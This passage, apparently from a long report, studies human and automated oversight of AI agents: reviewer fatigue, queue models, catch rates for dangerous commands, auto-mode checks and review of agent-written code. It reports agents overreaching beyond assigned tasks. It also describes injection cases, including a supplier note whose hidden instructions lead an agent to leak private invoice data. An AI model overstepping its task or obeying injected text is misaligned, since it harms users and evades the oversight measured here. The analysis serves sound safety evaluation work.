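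Demand for review can also change with the number of reviewers. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) models automated workflows that share a few experts. When a step fails, the software can attempt a repair or refer the failure to an expert for diagnosis. If experts are scarce, it may be best to use one who is free before trying a repair, since none may be available if the repair fails. With more experts, the software can try the repair first and refer the failure only if that doesn't work, so a larger team may spend fewer hours on diagnosis. In other simulations, larger teams received more requests before any repair was tried. A company therefore cannot assume that past requests will predict a larger team's workload.

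The three researchers also ran a simulation based on repair records for 177 software defects. Selective use of experts raised on-time completion by 3.3 percentage points compared with automated repair alone. Net value rose by 1.85%, but that gain was uncertain.

### Why busy reviewers check less

A long queue also changes how carefully it makes sense to check. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each item, estimates the chance π that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it. Let θ be the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other tasks. Let K be the loss from a missed error and κ the speed at which review finds errors. The first moments of checking reduce the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour, so checking is worthwhile only if

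π > θ / (κK)

As the queue grows, θ rises. The reviewer then lets more items through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. This happens even if the reviewer is conscientious and fully rested, because each minute spent checking delays more tasks when the queue is long.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad payments by spending one minute on each payment, one payment in 10,000 is bad, and each bad payment missed loses $50,000. If an hour of the reviewer's time costs $90, the best review lasts about 53 seconds and catches 87% of bad payments. If month-end delays raise that cost to $300, the best review lasts 22 seconds and catches 57%. Above about $690 an hour, checking an average payment costs more than it saves.

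Busy periods may also be riskier. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, errors become more common, the extra checking and corrections lengthen the queue, and the threshold for checking an item rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer would then approve an item with a 30% chance of error without examining it. The numbers are illustrative, and Bartolucci and Vivo say that a busier queue does not always raise the threshold.

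Checking less can also lengthen the wait if errors come back to the same team. Suppose the accountant spends 0.5 hours on each proposed settlement instead of 0.3, and this halves the share of errors that get through. The average human time per dispute falls from 0.8 to 0.75 hours, and the wait at 0.95 disputes an hour falls from 5.7 to 2.9 hours. The threshold rule leaves out part of this benefit because it holds K fixed as the queue grows, even though five hours of corrections delay more tasks when the team is busy. If K rose with the queue, the reviewer would still have a reason to check less, but a weaker one.

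### Reviewers who tire

Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewers never get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who does. An automated check gives each of 125 actions by a programming agent a risk score. Actions below a chosen score go ahead, and the rest go to a person. That person's chance of making the right decision on the nth review is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − capacity))

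A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there. A dangerous action can get through if the automated check allows it or the tired reviewer approves it.

At a capacity of 25, the safest policy escalated 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Doubling the capacity to 50 reduced the share that got through to 22% under the safest policy, which now escalated 72% of the actions, and to 39% when everything was escalated.

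Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data on real reviewers. Turan also chose which actions to label dangerous. To see how far others might disagree, Turan compared the judgments of three AI personas rather than human reviewers. The personas were language models told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45.

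The test set is also very different from ordinary work. Turan selected difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, about 52% of them would get through under full escalation, given the assumed curve. The reported 57% therefore partly reflects their positions in the queue.

Reducing escalation helps in this model only if the automated check can tell safe actions from dangerous ones. Even the most tired reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while an action that skips review is never caught, so if the check picked actions at random, it would be safest to escalate everything. The harm comes from safe actions that use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. The manufacturer could avoid much of this by collecting a day's payments and reviewing the riskiest first. Extra reviews at the end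 of the list could then only add to the number of bad payments caught that day. The manufacturer could also divide the work among several reviewers. Five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each would catch every dangerous action in Turan's test, although the simulation does not count their pay.

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They assume a different curve, in which performance improves at first and then declines. They also simulated the reviewers, who in sessions of 200 images peak after 5 to 20 images and decline fastest somewhere between the 50th and the 100th. A system that accounted for this pattern when assigning images was more accurate than systems that assumed constant human performance. On their curve, unlike on Turan's, a reviewer who sees only three or four actions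 a day never reaches peak performance, so a company could escalate too few actions for the reviewer to stay in practice.

### Where to place a fixed number of reviews

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, by An Luo and Jie Ding, works out the best times to review a long task when a company can review it only a few times. In their model, an agent goes through a fixed number of stages, and a person reviews some of them. They assume that the agent drifts further from what the person wants with every stage since the last review, and that each review removes a fixed share of the resulting error.

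If reviews cost nothing, the gaps between them should differ by at most one stage. Later reviews usually cost more because there is more work to read, so the gaps should stay the same or get longer as the task goes on. If the cost rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the start. For example, if each review removes 80% of the error and costs rise modestly, the best places for three reviews in a ten-stage task are stages 1, 4 and 9. With a very steep rise, they are stages 1, 2 and 3.

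Luo and Ding tested several schedules on two kinds of task, with AI models playing the agent, the human reviewer and the judge. On 40 literature reviews, reviewing at stages 1, 4 and 9 scored 5.06 out of 10, against 5.01 for stages 2, 5 and 8, and 3.93 for no review. On ten web pages, stages 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.74, against 7.56 for stages 2, 5 and 8, and 4.36 for no review. The differences between early and nearly even schedules are within the margin of error. The evidence against leaving reviews until late is stronger. On the literature reviews, waiting until stages 7, 8 and 9 required 60% more reading than the 1, 4 and 9 schedule for almost the same score.

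The proofs also assume that the agent can revise its earlier work after each review. This assumption suits a month-end report better than a supplier payment, which a later review cannot reverse. Luo and Ding's rule about gaps does not cover the period after the last review, and they suggest a fixed review at the end of the task. The manufacturer could therefore use an early review to catch a misread contract and still keep an approval step just before payment.

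In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested another model of timing on real people. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the final result looked wrong, these users typically searched the agent's steps from the beginning for the first error, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo the rest. The model places checks to minimise the expected time this process takes. Its inputs are the agent's error rate at each step and the time people take to confirm a result or find an error, which the researchers estimated in a pilot with ten people.

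In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They finished in 229 seconds on average with the model's schedule, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Early errors take longer to fix because the agent has to redo everything that follows. The model accounts only for time, so it would place too few checks before a late step that could lose $50,000. The researchers suggest that future versions add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

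The kind of action matters as well as its position. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomly sent each of an agent's proposed tool calls (its requests to use a piece of software) either to review or straight to execution, so they could estimate how much review itself changed the outcome. In a simulated customer-service job, review improved success for several kinds of order handling. In another test, its effect varied with the agent and the abilities the task required, and review may have done harm for some decisions. A schedule based only on the number of steps would miss these differences.

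### Predictions and missing measurements

The models predict that an agent whose errors take a long time to correct will lengthen the queue of a team with time to spare but may shorten the queue of an overloaded team. They also predict that reviewers will check less in busy periods, that harmless approvals can take attention away from dangerous ones, and that early checks will save the most work in long tasks with correctable errors. The size of these effects in a real company depends on quantities that are mostly unmeasured for agent approvals.

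| Quantity | What depends on it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved actions that need correction, and the hours each takes | Waiting time | Illustrative values |
| Speed at which review finds errors, and the cost of delay | When busy reviewers stop checking | Illustrative values |
| Catch rate after each further approval | Best share of actions to escalate | Assumed curves |
| Growth of error between reviews, and the share a review removes | Spacing of reviews | Illustrative values, with AI models as reviewers in tests |
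| Time to confirm a result or find an error | Spacing of reviews | A ten-person pilot on simulated tasks |

Corrections are hard to measure because the most costly ones are rare and may come months after the approval. For this reason, Bartolucci and Vivo consider the variability of AI-assisted work the hardest of their quantities to estimate. Workers report fatigue, and attention declines in experiments, so it is plausible that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as their workload grows. To find the shape of that decline, however, researchers would have to test the same people at many different workloads. Turan leaves such a study to future work and believes it would be the first for agent approvals.

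Companies could collect much of the missing data themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that they record how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long each decision takes and how many planted errors the reviewer catches. It also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

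These records could also help separate fatigue from time pressure, which look alike in the logs because both shorten reviews and increase missed errors. A reviewer under time pressure should become careful again as soon as the queue clears, while a tired one should keep missing errors until they rest. The manufacturer could plant a few false invoices on quiet afternoons that follow busy mornings. If the reviewer caught them, hiring a second reviewer for busy periods would probably help more than scheduling extra breaks.

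## Experiments on whether people catch harmful agent actions

The 13.6% catch rate in the earlier examples comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, an automated check reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, so that the user does not have to approve each one.

An outside research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text. The command never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

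People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. If a review costs $1.50 and one action in 10,000 is harmful, a review early in the session is justified only if a harmful action would cost at least about $88,000. After 50 or more prompts, that threshold rises to about $300,000.

The accuracy of Turan's simulated reviewer declined similarly, but it fell from 100% to a minimum of 20%, while Anthropic's testers started below 20%. Shorter shifts would therefore help only a little, since even fresh testers missed about five in six harmful commands. Tiredness may not be the only cause of the decline, because testers who see dozens of harmless prompts also have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

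### How much a person adds to the check

The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers in this table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that required approval from both the automated check and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than with the check alone. By the break-even rule, with a $1.50 review and harm in one action in 10,000, adding the person pays only if a harmful action costs more than about $2.6 million. Without the automated check, the same reviewer breaks even at about $110,000. The $2.6 million figure is based on just six commands that the person stopped and the check missed, so the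 true value could plausibly be anywhere from $1.2 million to $7 million.

If the testers and the check made mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They caught 6, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to catch too. Mallah's warning that whatever fools one model may fool a second seems to apply to human reviewers as well.

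The study has important limits. Anthropic tested its own product and benefits when customers let its agents work longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own systems, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. The commands were clearly dangerous, so both people and the check might do worse on subtler ones. The published results omit how often the check blocked harmless commands and how long the testers spent on each prompt, so readers cannot calculate how much either method disrupts work overall.

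More than one group has found a low human catch rate. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (a blog post with the same title as the company's), accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check. At that rate, the check would cut the expected losses of the manufacturer's invoice agent from $10,000 to about $1,100 a month, assuming no other guardrail. Adding a reviewer as good as the testers would cost $3,000 and prevent about $57 of the remaining losses.

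Willison worries more about prompt injection and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. The company had hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, Anthropic also reports that only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models without the check, so the test is weak evidence about the check. Willison doubts that any automated check could stop, for example, a malicious software package that comes with instructions to install it as a routine step before running tests. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

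Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. The study supports this advice only in some cases. If one change in 100 would cause harm, the second layer breaks even when each harmful change would lose the business about $26,000, which a serious outage could easily exceed. A better reviewer would also lower the break-even loss. If one action in 10,000 would cause harm, it would be about $230,000 for a reviewer who caught 60% of the commands that the check missed.

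### People who caught more

Another experiment from August 2026 did have a catch rate of about 60%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) was preregistered, so its main analyses were on record before the data came in. The final sample of 113 US residents, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Their assigned tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

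The experiment compared three arrangements:

- **Plain approval:** 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- **Automated review:** a model let eight actions proceed and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. This group had 44 people.
- **Written rules:** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, namely spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

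The written rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than plain approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Later recruits all went into the written-rules group, so its final sample was not fully randomised. In the initial randomised sample, the written rules blocked 25 points less overreach than plain approval.

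The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". This sent most decisions back to a prompt, where participants approved 67% of the overreaching actions. Rules set to "allow" let through only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

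Under plain approval, people approved about 40% of overreaching actions at the prompt and so caught about 60%, more than four times the rate of the testers in the coding study, although they spent only about eight seconds on each decision. The 40% figure comes from an exploratory analysis, and it is the same in the initial and final samples because the plain-approval group was the same 34 people in both.

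Several differences could explain this. Overreach made up 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study, while the coding study had one dangerous command per session. Before the task, Yan's participants answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, and five of these described overreach similar to what they later reviewed. The prompts they saw were in plain language and gave details such as the amount or the recipient, whereas a programmer has to work out what a command will do. Reviewing was also their whole job, while the testers in the coding study were in the middle of a coding task.

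Session length is probably not the main reason, since the testers' catch rate was low from the start. The questions and their wording can't fully explain it either, because the people who wrote rules saw the same questions and wording and still approved two thirds of the overreach that reached them. Participants may also have disagreed about what counts as overreach. Under plain approval, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would probably consider helpful. Excluding that action, the group's catch rate was 68%.

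The higher catch rate came with many wrong refusals. Under plain approval, participants refused about 6% of the actions their tasks required. If a wrong refusal costs the manufacturer $300, a reviewer who refused 6% of good payments would cost it almost $18 per payment while preventing about $3 of loss. A reviewer at work would have to become less suspicious, and would then catch fewer harmful actions.

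Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, gives a rough estimate of how much lower the catch rate would be. In this model, harmful requests raise more suspicion on average, and the reviewer refuses any request that raises suspicion above a threshold. If Yan's participants were equally able to tell good requests from bad but refused only 1% of the good ones, their catch rate would fall from 60% to about 30%. It would fall to about 10% if they refused one good request in 1,000. This calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions and treats the group as one average reviewer, but it suggests that the rarity of harm could account for much of the gap between the two studies.

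### Whether better prompts and more time help

A reviewer can also miss harm because the approval prompt leaves out the evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and the prompt doesn't show that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

 
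The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to one of four displays, 20 people to each. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Median time | Cost at $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | $0.41 |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | $0.59 |
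| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | $0.97 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | $0.83 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The advantage of the last display over the full log is uncertain, because the interval around the estimate includes the possibility of no effect. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers missed 7 out of 30 with either display. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the study.

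For a payment with an expected loss of $5.00, replacing the short description with the last display would prevent another $1.54 of loss for $0.42 more of the reviewer's time. But reviewers also refused about six more harmless requests in every hundred, and the gain disappears if each wrong refusal costs more than about $19. Reviewers would probably refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often in a job where harm is rare.

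Hossain and colleagues also tested an automated monitor and, unlike Anthropic, reported its false alarms. It caught 107 of 120 violations (89%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless cases. If one payment in 10,000 is bad, those rates would produce about 470 false alarms for every bad payment caught, so a monitor with a high catch rate can still be expensive to run. The monitor might do better or worse in an accounts department, because the test cases were scripted.

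Longer reviews do not reliably find more errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they succeeded and 5.8 when they failed. Part of that difference is time spent repairing the code, so the difference does not prove that looking for longer helps.

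What people checked seems to have mattered more. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required tests, for example by running another example or asking the agent to check its own work. These extra checks produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and people misread it in five of those. They also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed. A company therefore can't rely on a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals need a second look.

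Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. Feedback may explain the increase, but so could practice. An obvious failure seemed to make participants more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because only six people were in the second group. If the effect is real, a company that plants errors to keep reviewers alert would have to do so often.

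*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent's answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Average accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, and the average time was 221 seconds instead of 233. Neither difference is reliable with so few people. More worryingly, when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. At nearly four minutes each, these reviews would also be too expensive to use on the manufacturer's average payment.

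All of these experiments measured performance over a short period. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on older automation research to argue that long-term use of agents erodes the attention and skill that reviewers need. If so, a company's reviewers could get worse over months even if they took regular breaks.

### When people can overrule the check

In many escalation systems, an automated check flags an action and a person then makes the final decision. If reviewers treated flagged commands as the testers in the coding study treated ordinary prompts, this arrangement would stop only the 137 commands (13%) that both the testers and the check caught, whereas the check by itself stopped 89%.

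People will presumably look harder at a flagged action, but they may still approve it when they shouldn't. In Yan's automated-review group, the model flagged every overreaching action, and participants knew that they would be asked about uncertain cases. They still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. The model's perfect detection rate comes from only one set of 18 actions, and Yan cites an outside stress test in which automated permission systems missed some violations when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

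Economists studied similar problems before AI agents existed. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs but let managers overrule its recommendations. After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer, but managers who overruled it more often hired people who left sooner. If those managers had mostly been using good private information about applicants, overruling the test should have led to better hires.

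The ability to overrule well also varies between people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A company could plant errors to find out which of its reviewers overrule well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI.

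A reviewer may still have information that the check lacks, such as that a supplier really has changed banks. It is hard to use that knowledge without also letting people click past every warning. In Anthropic's auto mode, the check is designed never to approve the most serious category of actions, which includes sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. However, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval, so people decide whether to approve actions in some of the sessions that the check flagged as most suspicious.

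The manufacturer could apply the stricter rule to changes to bank details. The agent would be unable to make these changes, and an employee would enter the new account only after phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

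## Records and case studies from companies that run agents

Company records show how people approve actions in their own systems, where they would face the consequences of a mistake. But people also choose their own settings and tasks, so groups with different approval rates or losses may also differ in experience, the work they do and how much risk they accept.

Much of the published data concerns Claude Code. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

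### What an approval rate can show

The 97% figure is weak evidence for that. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of all actions, so users who refuse 3% are probably refusing many harmless ones. The approval rate for harmful actions alone is more useful, and the paid testers' 13.6% catch rate is much better evidence of it.

People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. They may prefer another design or notice that they forgot to mention a requirement. Once they have corrected the plan, the resulting commands should rarely surprise them, so even careful users would refuse commands less often.

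Reviewing plans appears to be good value, based on a rough calculation. Suppose answering a prompt takes ten seconds, reviewing a plan takes three minutes and the user's time costs $90 an hour. Users would spend about $8 worth of time answering prompts for each command they refuse, and about $12 worth reviewing plans for each plan they reject. Refusing a command usually changes one step, while rejecting a bad plan can save hours of misdirected work. However, reviewing a plan will not catch a dangerous command that the agent adds later.

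The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produce a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. The remaining prompts are probably for less routine actions, which makes a 97% approval rate somewhat more worrying.

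An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%, so refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved, or the more demanding users may have stopped using approval prompts.

Anthropic's February 2026 research on autonomy found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop checking each step in advance and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Like Nadella's emergency brake, that would come too late to stop a single payment. Anthropic cautions that manual approval is the default, so some of the difference may come from people learning how to choose the settings they always wanted.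 People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent before they could count as experienced.

### Manual approval compared with the automated check

Anthropic also found that, among its business customers, users of auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests than users who approve actions themselves. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it is merged into the main code.

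Productive people may be more likely to choose auto mode. Suppose heavy users submit ten pull requests a week and light users submit five, whichever mode they use. If half of the auto mode users are heavy users, that group averages 7.5. If a fifth of the other users are heavy users, their group averages 6. The auto mode group then submits 25% more per person even though the mode has no effect.

Users' experience could produce this pattern. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one large company and found that their output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as they used it more. Experienced users also approve more actions automatically, so a comparison of modes would have to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of experience. Anthropic does not say whether it did this.

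Anthropic also compared harm in sessions with manual approval and sessions in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

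These percentages depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged. For example, manual and auto mode would be equally risky if each had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 20. But if the system flagged all the harmful sessions and enough harmless ones to total 317 in manual mode and 833 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. If it flagged auto mode sessions less often, auto mode's true advantage would be larger than it looks.

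Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that no one was asked to approve. A user who has written a broad rule allowing Python commands sees no prompt when the agent runs one, whereas auto mode ignores such rules and checks the command. The comparison therefore shows how the two products perform as people use them, and does not isolate the effect of careful review. Auto mode sessions also probably run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm and may bias the comparison against auto mode.

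In the controlled study, testers let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did, but the ratio in the flagged sessions is only about 2.6 to one. This may be because developers look harder at commands that affect their own work, or because real harmful actions are harder for the check to detect.

Anthropic's own earlier tests partly support the second explanation. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

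The same article gives the false-alarm rate that the later study left out. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the check raises about 48 false alarms for every harmful action it stops, about a tenth as many as the monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested. Most of these 48 cause little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way without waiting for a person.

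Anthropic writes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. The benefit therefore depends on how careful the replaced reviewers were, which a company can't judge from the average user's approval rate.

### Stanford's 51 successful deployments

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), a report from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, covers a wider range of work. It is based on interviews with executives and project leaders about 51 successful AI deployments at 41 organisations. Only about a fifth of the deployments were agents that completed tasks without human intervention.

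They sorted the deployments into three kinds of oversight:

- **Escalation:** the AI handles at least 80% of the work alone, and people review exceptions or a sample of no more than 20%.
- **Approval:** a person approves every output before anything happens.
- **Collaboration:** a person and the AI work together throughout each task.

The median productivity gain was 71% under escalation and 30% under approval. Pereira and colleagues warn that the difference partly reflects the choice of tasks, so dropping approval would not necessarily more than double a company's gain. Companies tend to use escalation for high-volume work with recoverable errors, and approval for regulated or high-stakes work. The averages for individual business functions show how much the task matters.

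| Function | Typical oversight | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| IT operations | Escalation | 90% |
| Field service | Approval | 80% |
| Customer support | Escalation | 71% |
| Clinical documentation | Approval | 66% |
| Coding | Collaboration | 54% |
| Claims processing | Escalation | 50% |

Doctors have to approve every AI-written clinical note, yet the average gain is 66%, probably because checking a note takes much less time than writing one. Spending one minute reviewing each output saves 90% of the time on a task that takes ten minutes by hand, but only 50% on a task that takes two.

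The size of the gap also depends on how the report groups the cases. A later chapter gives median gains of 71% for fully agentic deployments, 40% for "high automation" and 22% for deployments with a person in the loop. The definition of high automation is almost the same as that of escalation, so the advantage of reviewing only exceptions could be 41 percentage points or 18, depending on the chapter.

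Leaving out failures could bias the result in either direction. The sample would not include a company that abandoned an agent after an unreviewed mistake, or one that dropped a promising project because of its approval process. The gains are also mostly self-reported.

A logistics company's case closely resembles the manufacturer's invoice agent. The company receives more than 100,000 invoices a year and used AI to read them and enter them in its accounts. The AI was 85% accurate, and the company cut the staff on this work from seven to two. If that means 15,000 invoices a year need attention, the two employees have about 15 minutes for each. Having a person also spend one minute approving every invoice would take about 1,670 hours a year, less than one more full-time job. The company would still keep at least four fifths of the saving in staff, although the reviewer might tire. The report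 does not give the cost of the remaining errors.

Compliance and regulation caused delays in 21% of cases, the same share as poor data and poorly documented processes. Legal, HR, risk and compliance staff were the most common source of resistance, at 35%, ahead of the people who would use the AI, at 23%. Legal or compliance teams had blocked an earlier attempt in 18% of cases, sometimes by delaying it for months. These figures support BCG's complaint about slow approval of whole projects, but they do not measure how long an agent waits for permission to act. They may understate the problem, since a project that legal staff stopped permanently could not be among the successes. Pereira and colleagues found that these departments often became supporters once they had a role in governing the project.

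### How long agent-written code waits for review

Software projects provide much better data on waiting times, because platforms such as GitHub record when someone opens, approves and merges each pull request. Approval of a pull request covers a whole piece of work, so it resembles signing off a batch of payments more than allowing a single command.

*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) examined vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects for running language models. In the most recent period, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it was about 25 hours for vLLM and 15 hours for SGLang, but one in ten took more than two weeks. These figures include code written by people. Automated reviewers start much sooner. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the median wait for a first automated review was between 1.2 and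 4.7 minutes.

Studies disagree on whether agent-written code waits longer than human code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agents' pull requests merge several times faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found them faster in every quarter, but only negligibly. A shorter wait may just mean that the changes are simpler or that nobody looks at them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

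Much of the delay seems to come from the reviewing team. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that information available when a pull request was opened explained only a modest part of the time to merge, and suggests that reviewers' availability and team practices play a major role. A company with long waits might therefore gain more from adding reviewers or setting priorities than from removing the approval step.

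The share of agents' pull requests that gets merged varies too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers of popular projects merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests, or 61%. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests from agents and people in five projects where the same maintainers reviewed both. The projects merged 41% of the agents' and 80% of the people's.

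Part of that difference arose because people could skip the approval step, so not all of it reflects stricter treatment of agents. At Airbyte, a project for moving data between systems, someone other than the author approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests. The project still merged 152 of the 162, mostly because authors merged their own unapproved work. Across the five projects, 95% of agents' approved pull requests were merged, compared with 96% of people's. In another project, crewAI, the gap arose at the approval step, where reviewers approved 11% of agents' pull requests and 72% of people's.

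It is also unclear how often people review agent-written code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found a recorded review for 71% of agents' pull requests, but most of those reviews came only from other AI tools. People took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues found more human involvement in a different sample. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% to near the rate for human-written ones, which was about 14%. Agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

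### What one company's approvals meant

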